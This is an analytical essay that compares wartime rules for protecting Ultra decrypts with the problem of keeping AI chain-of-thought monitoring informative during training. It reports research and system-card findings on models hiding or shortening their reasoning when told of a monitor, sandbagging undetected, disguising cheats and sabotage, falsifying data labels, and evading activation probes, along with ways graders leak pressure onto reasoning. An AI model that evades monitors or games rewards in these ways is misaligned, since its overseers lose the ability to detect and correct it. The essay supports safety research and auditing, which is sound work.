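The review gives an example based on the affected grader, which scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a goal such as gaining power for itself in 0.1 per cent of those attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only then. That would be 15 of every million attempts. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The graders' scores would look almost unchanged, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal.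 Its reasoning about hints, proofs and cheating could remain as informative as before, and its score would then stay the same.

Whether so few attempts could teach a model anything depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI treats as a commercial secret. If the run involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood supposed it might have, the 15 attempts per million would contain about 150 million tokens. OpenAI answered part of this concern with experiments that deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one exposed more samples to grading than the training of any released model had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded, but thought a rare admission of bad motives might respond to training at a different speed.

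Redwood gave roughly a 3 per cent chance that the exposure had led the models to suppress such admissions. Even if it had, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most harmful actions, because a model would probably still have to think about how to carry them out. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals.

The assessment also depends on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing the post, but it still called some things fine based on evidence it hadn't shared. Redwood wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

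### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

A developer could fix every such error and still put pressure on the reasoning. In the policy-gradient formula given earlier, the same reward drives the updates to the reasoning and the answer, so a penalty based only on the answer also changes what reasoning the training reinforces.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that rewarding a model for its answers can also change its reasoning. First, the same network writes both, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning too. Second, the reasoning influences the answer that follows, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to harmless-looking answers, rewarding the answers also reinforces that reasoning.

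A related research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes simple ways to test for this. In one task, a model had to work out from examples whether a new object would set off a detector. It lost reward if it used the word "detector" in its final answer, but could use it freely in its reasoning. If the word became rarer in the reasoning too, the penalty had spilled over. In another task, the model used a command line to submit answers to a checking program. The program's file contained the correct answer, which the model could look up with ordinary commands.

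The paper on output supervision proposes a remedy for each mechanism. For the first, one network writes the reasoning and a separate one writes the answer, so the habits of the second don't carry over. For the second, the developer applies the penalty only to the answer. If T is the reward for doing the task and P the penalty on the answer, the update becomes:

∇J = E[(T − b₁) × Σ ∇ log π(zₜ) + (T − P − b₂) × Σ ∇ log π(yₜ)]

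The first sum, which covers the reasoning, no longer contains P. In three settings, the remedies gave a better combination of task performance and monitorability than ordinary training. Neither remedy is complete on its own, because separate networks don't stop a shared reward from favouring harmless-looking notes, and a targeted penalty still changes parameters that both kinds of writing use.

In Redwood's post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt suspects that spillover has affected Claude models more than the accidental exposures have. He points to the same kind of overlap between private reasoning and replies that Anthropic noticed in Mythos Preview, and thinks it is a large part of why Claude models' reasoning seems less revealing than that of OpenAI's models. He offers this as a guess, and nobody has yet run an experiment that separates the effects of spillover from those of the exposures.

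Anwar and colleagues found that the task reward can cause trouble even without a penalty for looking bad. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In another, the model had to judge pairs of responses that people had rated equally good, and it earned more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, a program earned the reward only if it passed some tests and failed others. For comparison, they trained other copies on rewards that matched the instructions.

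By the end, the models with the faulty reward broke the instructions 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the comparison models. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the violations. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the answer could be three times too long. The average g-mean² was 0.13, lower than a coin toss would score, mainly because the monitor raised so few flags.

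In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, by contrast, a model with a faulty reward and no penalty openly planned its cheats. The tasks may explain the difference, because a model has to work out how to make a testing tool skip its tests but can write too many words without planning to. Yan and Hewitt's models were also much less capable than current frontier systems, and their monitor was given only the task and the reasoning. A monitor that could count the words in the answer would have caught every violation in the first task.

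The researchers found a partial remedy that doesn't grade the reasoning. They showed a language model attempts that had earned different rewards, asked it to infer what the reward favoured, and added the best description to the training prompts. Models trained this way discussed the real reward in their reasoning, in one case writing "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require anyone to know about the flaw in the reward beforehand, but it needs attempts that reveal it.

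### Habits passed on from earlier models

Correcting the code doesn't correct models already trained with it, and developers use those models to train new ones. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had themselves learned from transcripts of still earlier ones. The chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic describes this as the main indirect pressure it knows of on Mythos Preview's reasoning.

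OpenAI also sometimes fine-tunes models on their predecessors' outputs, according to Redwood's review. A model could therefore learn to leave something out of its reasoning even if no grader had ever read that reasoning. The developer would find this hard to trace, because each example might look normal. The review warns developers not to focus so much on preventing accidental grading that they neglect inheritance and spillover, which might do more damage.

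A reader of the review suggested that the examples could cause harm even if they came from a perfectly monitorable model. They might teach the new model that its reasoning should look respectable, when it would otherwise have learned to reason openly about misconduct. The reader was unsure how much this mattered in practice, because a model without such examples might reason in the polished style of its ordinary answers anyway.

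### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI believes that it kept graders from reading Astra's reasoning to any significant extent. Even so, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that the model is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models.

OpenAI tested monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and output, or everything. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths when the monitor saw the reasoning or everything, and higher when it saw only the actions and output. Most of the drop for reasoning came from Astra writing less. Its notes were more often empty or nearly so, and they left out or played down evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote as much as Sol, but it remained in tests of destructive actions and in one set of health questions. In programming tasks that could not be done honestly, Astra often described its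 cheat as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more explicit about getting around the constraint.

The higher score for actions is less reassuring than it seems. In a test where both models secretly leaked the same confidential figures, Astra scored higher on monitorability because it hid them more clumsily.

Astra also has much more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately answered badly, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

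Astra sometimes became harder to monitor without being told to hide. When OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system, a monitor reading its reasoning caught every successful attack. The detection rate fell substantially when a message told Astra that such a monitor was present, and some successful attacks then contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every one.

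In one of the tests behind the monitorability score, OpenAI also asked Astra to make itself less monitorable, and the monitor caught fewer of its cheats. Asking Astra to be more monitorable did not help the monitor catch more. A model could therefore deliberately distort the measurement developers use to decide whether its reasoning is still informative.

The card offers a partial explanation. OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the network's design did not cause the increase in control. That increase came with a greater ability to work without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on maths problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might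 have seen some of the problems before. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability and now speaks for OpenAI on this work, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence.

*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that this fully explains the decline, because the drop was larger than the earlier trend would suggest. OpenAI had reported in March that RL reduced models' control over their reasoning, but Astra's control increased during RL. The post also mentions recurrent depth, a design that passes activations through some layers repeatedly, so the network can do more computation before it writes each token. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little of this, with minimal effect. Another possible cause is the public discussion of CoT monitoring in training data, which Hubinger had warned about. Spillover from training on outputs could also increase control during RL, but OpenAI was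 still investigating the cause when it published the card.

### Checks that could catch a leak

Direct exposure is fairly easy to test for. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8 per cent of episodes are exposed, the chance that none of the 100 samples includes an exposed episode is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to find this way. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, 100 samples would have about a 1 per cent chance of including an exposed episode, and an auditor would need about 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance. Redwood therefore suggests concentrating some audits on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

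A second check is to change only the chain of thought in an attempt and score it again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is using the reasoning. A developer can run this check automatically on every environment before training starts. The changes should include the kind of remark the developer most wants to preserve, such as a plan to cheat, because a grader that ignores changes of wording might still lower the score for a remark like that.

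It takes many comparisons to detect a small effect of the reasoning on a grader's scores. Redwood's review gives the example of a grader that the reasoning affects only 1 per cent of the time, shifting the score by one point out of ten. The average shift is 0.01 points. If a grader's scores for the same attempt typically vary by about one point, a standard rule of thumb calls for roughly 160,000 scores with the reasoning and as many without it to detect that shift reliably. The review also recommends that developers report the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. Outsiders could then estimate how much of the training pressure had reached the chain of thought.

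Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a reasonably reliable process for checking environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are guesses about another company's systems, but even several times that much work would be small compared with the work of training a frontier model.

Neither check would detect spillover or inherited habits, because in those cases the grader has no access to the reasoning. To look for them, a developer has to measure the model during training and, where possible, repeat part of the run without the suspected cause. It has to test for rare admissions as well as common forms of cheating. OpenAI has said it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. In September it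 planned to publish more about this approach in the following months.

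## Where the comparison with Ultra holds and where it fails

Writers on AI have drawn lessons from Bletchley Park before. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* warns against planning as if an opponent will never adapt, and recalls that the engineers of Hut 8, the naval Enigma section, did not expect to find a permanent solution. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of the rules for using Ultra with the rules for training on a monitor, so this one has to rest on the separate records of each.

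### What the two cases share

Ultra and a model's unsupervised reasoning are both revealing because nobody shaped the text for the observer, and both keep their value only while the watched party doesn't adapt. Acting on either source puts that value at risk, though in different ways. Most attacks based on Ultra did the source no harm, but a few might have lost the Allies nearly all of it. Training against a monitor does its damage gradually, as when OpenAI's monitor slowly lost its ability to catch the penalized model's cheating. This is why Mowshowitz wants developers to use even indirect pressure sparingly.

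Damage in one place can also spread. The War Department's 1943 agreement with the British warned that a leak at any one point would endanger the intelligence "in all theaters of war and for all services". Training has similarly broad effects, because a model uses the same parameters to write its reasoning on every task. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues found in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that training against a monitor could lead a model to obscure dangerous reasoning in tasks it had not trained on. One careless grader in a set of office tasks might therefore make security tests less informative. In both cases, the damage need not spread everywhere. After the sinkings of March 1944, for example, the German navy changed the settings for individual U-boats but kept the machine.

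### Why cover doesn't work on training

The Allies would lose their source after an attack only if a German officer noticed something odd, inferred that the cipher was to blame and persuaded his superiors to change it. Cover was meant to prevent the inference. The German naval staff noticed many odd events but found another explanation for each.

RL doesn't depend on any of those steps. A low score changes the model even if the model has no information about the monitor. A false explanation for the score would make no difference, because the update uses only the number.

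Hiding the penalty among other rewards doesn't help either. The Allies could add one village to a long list of bombing targets, and the Germans would learn little from seeing it bombed. Suppose a developer tries something similar by adding a penalty of 0.1 to a reward that varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, for other reasons. Nobody could see the penalty by comparing two attempts. But over 10,000 flagged attempts and 10,000 unflagged ones, the average difference of 0.1 is about seven times its standard error:

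√(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.014

Training updates accumulate in a way similar to this average, although training doesn't calculate it. The random variation mostly cancels out, leaving the effect of the penalty. A smaller penalty slows the change but doesn't hide which behavior the reward favors.

But developers can act on a monitor's findings more freely than the Allies could act on Ultra. The Germans could learn something from any attack, however carefully the Allies arranged it. A model's parameters do not change when an engineer reads its reasoning, reports it and cancels the release. As long as nothing from the monitor reaches training, a developer can act on the findings openly and as often as it likes. The findings can still influence models indirectly, for example if the developer uses them to choose between models or publishes an account that later models will train on.

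### Losses that look like good conduct

Bletchley's staff knew when they lost the U-boat traffic in 1942, because they could no longer read it. A developer sees fewer flags whether its monitor has failed or its model has improved, and it can be hard to tell which, as with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn of 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of its coding agent. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. But Astra is also harder to monitor. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor caught less than half as much of Astra's misconduct as of Sol's.

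That is possible, but a real improvement seems more likely. Serious misconduct here meant acts such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Such acts leave evidence in the model's actions, and OpenAI's production monitor reads actions as well as reasoning. The figures would be much weaker evidence about deliberately poor work, because it can look like an honest mistake.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had a similar difficulty. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Measuring monitorability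 may not settle such doubts, because a model could stop mentioning a bad goal while its monitorability score stayed the same, as in the example from Redwood Research's review.

The Allies once lost intelligence in this quieter way, when the Germans sent their orders for the Ardennes offensive by courier. Astra's empty or nearly empty chains of thought are similar, because a monitor can read all of them and still miss what matters.

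### Restoring a model and correcting it

The Allies could not make a German admiral forget a suspicion, but developers who find damage in a model can return to a copy saved earlier in training, remove the cause and continue. They lose the training done since that copy.

This changes the earlier calculation of whether to risk a source. In that example, an attack without cover gained 1 and had a 5 per cent chance of destroying a source worth 60, for a net loss of 2. Suppose now that a developer has a chance *r* of noticing the damage in time, and that restoring the model then costs 5:

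net value = 1 − 0.05 × [5*r* + 60 × (1 − *r*)]

The developer has a net gain of 0.2 if *r* is 0.8 and a net loss of about 0.6 if *r* is 0.5. The break-even value is about 0.73, so saved copies justify the risk only if the developer has some other way to find out that the monitor has failed. An error may also last too long for restoration to be easy. Redwood Research noted that the error that exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning "went unnoticed for a long time". Restoring an earlier copy also means losing any useful abilities the model has gained since. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning in future runs.

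Another difference is that developers lose more by holding a signal back. The Allies wanted to defeat the German navy, and acting on Ultra could never have made the Germans more cooperative. If the Allies let a convoy pass, they lost the chance to sink that convoy. A developer wants the model to behave better, and any fault the developer leaves in place will recur in every copy. If a model is used a million times a day and a fault appears in one of every 1,000 uses, the fault does harm 1,000 times a day. Training on a monitor's verdicts might prevent some of that harm.

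MI5's handling of its double agents is a closer parallel, because MI5 wanted particular conduct from them and used decrypts to check whether it was getting it. But MI5 had many agents and could stop using one it doubted. A company with a single frontier model has more reason to try to correct it.

### Are internal states an independent check?

Ultra decrypts could expose a double agent because other people had written the messages. A model writes its own chain of thought, so reading it is more like reading an agent's private notebook. The agent may be franker there than in his reports, but he still decides what to write.

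The chain of thought is a better check when the model can't do the task without it. U-boats at sea had to report by radio, so they kept supplying Bletchley with messages even while Dönitz worried about the cipher. Armies could avoid radio when they had couriers or cables. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body for frontier AI developers, makes the equivalent distinction between harms that require complex reasoning and harms that don't, and recommends monitoring the chain of thought as one layer of protection among several.

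Internal states seem more independent, because a model doesn't compose its activations for a reader. But the same network produces them, and it may be able to change them on purpose. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 25 open models with 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. The researchers told each model to copy a neutral sentence while either thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread, or not thinking about it. They measured how strongly the concept appeared in the activations.

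Every model could strengthen a concept on request, and most could vary how much, although as far as the researchers knew, nobody had trained them to. But no model could confine the change to a chosen layer, and their timing was imprecise. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.54. Size didn't predict the score, and the highest-scoring model had only 8 billion parameters. In most families, newer models scored lower than older ones. But when the researchers tested saved copies of two models from different stages of ordinary training, the later copies scored higher.

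Kowalski and colleagues also tried probes set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of ordinary cases. In most of the nine models tested, the probes caught nearly every case in which the model was thinking about the concept as instructed. When the model was told not to think about it, they caught only 5 to 21 per cent of cases. The researchers describe this as evading the monitor, but the probe would also detect nothing if the model really wasn't thinking about the concept. An experiment would show concealment only if the model used a concept in its work while hiding it from the probe. Their experiment also used simple, harmless concepts, such as bread, which may be easier to control than deception.

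*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found less control. In one experiment, the researchers fixed the wording of the sentence, so a model could change the reading only through its activations. Three of ten models changed it significantly. In another, the models chose their own sentences, and some changed the readings considerably, but no model gained a significant advantage from having access to its own activations. Two of the three models that succeeded in the fixed-wording experiment, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, were near the bottom of Kowalski and colleagues' scale. The two studies may be measuring different abilities, and neither ranking reliably shows which models can hide something.

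For now, activations are probably a more independent check than the chain of thought, provided nobody trains on them. The neurofeedback paper cites an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to disguise harmless concepts learned to evade monitors it had never encountered. Kowalski and colleagues advise developers not to train models against activation monitors, because this might hide a model's ability to evade them without removing it.

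Records that the model doesn't write, such as test results and server logs, may come closest to the decrypts. OpenAI gave Astra real coding work and told it to carry out a secret act of sabotage while doing it. Monitors with access to its actions did much better than monitors that had only its reasoning. A monitor designed for this test, with access to everything, almost always caught Astra. But OpenAI had made that monitor very sensitive, with little concern for false alarms. OpenAI's production system, which has to keep false alarms lower, sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that would alert the security team.

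### A model that knows someone is reading

Models can also adapt without further training. If a model learns from its instructions or training data that a monitor will read its reasoning, it might write differently. This case is the closest to Ultra because the model, like the Germans, needs both a reason to change and the ability to do so.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured how well models can control their reasoning. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks from established tests of science, general knowledge, programming and software tool use. Each task combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. A model's score was the share of its chains of thought that followed the instruction.

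One study tested 13 reasoning models. The frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Their reasoning often included statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it.

Larger open models had somewhat more control, though the benefit of size tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during RL, by a factor of more than ten in one small model trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased control slightly but noticeably. The researchers also used software to search for prompts that increased it further, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

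The Germans could have made their ciphers secure but did not believe they needed to. These models, by contrast, knew about the monitor because the researchers had told them, but they could do little about it.

OpenAI called the result reassuring, but said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It described the test as an early warning and began including it in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which it reported almost no control. Six months later, Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking had.

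| Model | Length of reasoning | Share that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750–1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750–1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

Only the last three rows are directly comparable, because the first two are for longer reasoning, which is harder to control. The increase appeared in all three of OpenAI's question sets and for all eight kinds of instruction. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with an unrelated scene, as instructed, and still answered a factual question correctly. Nothing in that reasoning would have helped a monitor understand the answer. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could do this on problems it had to reason through.

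The test is a flawed measure of danger because a model obeying an open instruction about lowercase letters is cooperating, and may have no tendency to hide anything. OpenAI acknowledged that the ideal test would use models that had developed bad goals on their own, and that this test's narrow range of instructions might overestimate or underestimate the ability that matters. It is more worrying that Astra shortened its reasoning when it received a message about a monitor, since nobody had asked it to.

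Secrecy would help against this kind of adaptation, as it helped the Allies, but developers have already given up most of it by publishing papers and system cards about their monitors. A developer could still keep some details private, such as what a particular probe looks for. That would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the probe works. The Allies did not have to satisfy outside auditors, and kept Ultra an official secret into the 1970s.

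### Which Allied rules carry over

The rule of restricting access also applies to AI training, but the risk comes from a different place. The Allies had to worry that prisoners who knew about Ultra might talk. An engineer does no harm by reading a model's reasoning, but giving that reasoning to the programs that set rewards and choose training data is dangerous. The War Department's agreement allowed Ultra only to those who needed it for their duties. By that standard, a grader usually doesn't need the reasoning, because it can score finished code without it.

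The rule on separate handling carries over almost unchanged. Under the agreement, reports should not mix Ultra with intelligence from other sources. If mixing was unavoidable, the whole report had to be restricted in the same way as Ultra. A developer following this rule would protect any dataset selected with the help of a filter that read the chain of thought. The rule would have covered Anthropic's fine-tuning examples for Mythos Preview.

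The agreement also covered a second, lower grade of material from easier ciphers, which commanders could use tactically and share more widely. This resembles the proposal to train on some signals and hold others back. But the two grades were closely connected, so the agreement required a high degree of secrecy for the lower one too. Developers have similar reason for caution, because training on one monitor can weaken another.

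The British regulations prohibited risking Ultra for a momentary tactical advantage, and developers should similarly not risk a monitor for a slightly better test score. The Allies could meet this bar by arranging cover for the source, but a developer that wants to train on a monitor's signal can't, so the bar for training should be higher than the Allied one. The bar for investigating or reporting a problem can be much lower.

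Someone also has to apply the rules. The agreement gave the director of the Government Code and Cypher School the final decision on what reached commanders in the field. A developer could give similar authority to the people who maintain its monitors, who have less to gain than the training team does from a higher score.

Each country also promised to tell the other immediately if it learned that an enemy had compromised one of the other's ciphers. AI companies could warn each other about monitors that no longer work, though competitors have less incentive to do so than wartime allies.

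The rule on burning messages should not carry over at all. A captured decrypt could reveal Ultra to the Germans, but a stored transcript does no damage if training never uses it. OpenAI searched its records of past runs and discovered that its graders had seen the chain of thought. It could not have done this if it had destroyed the records.
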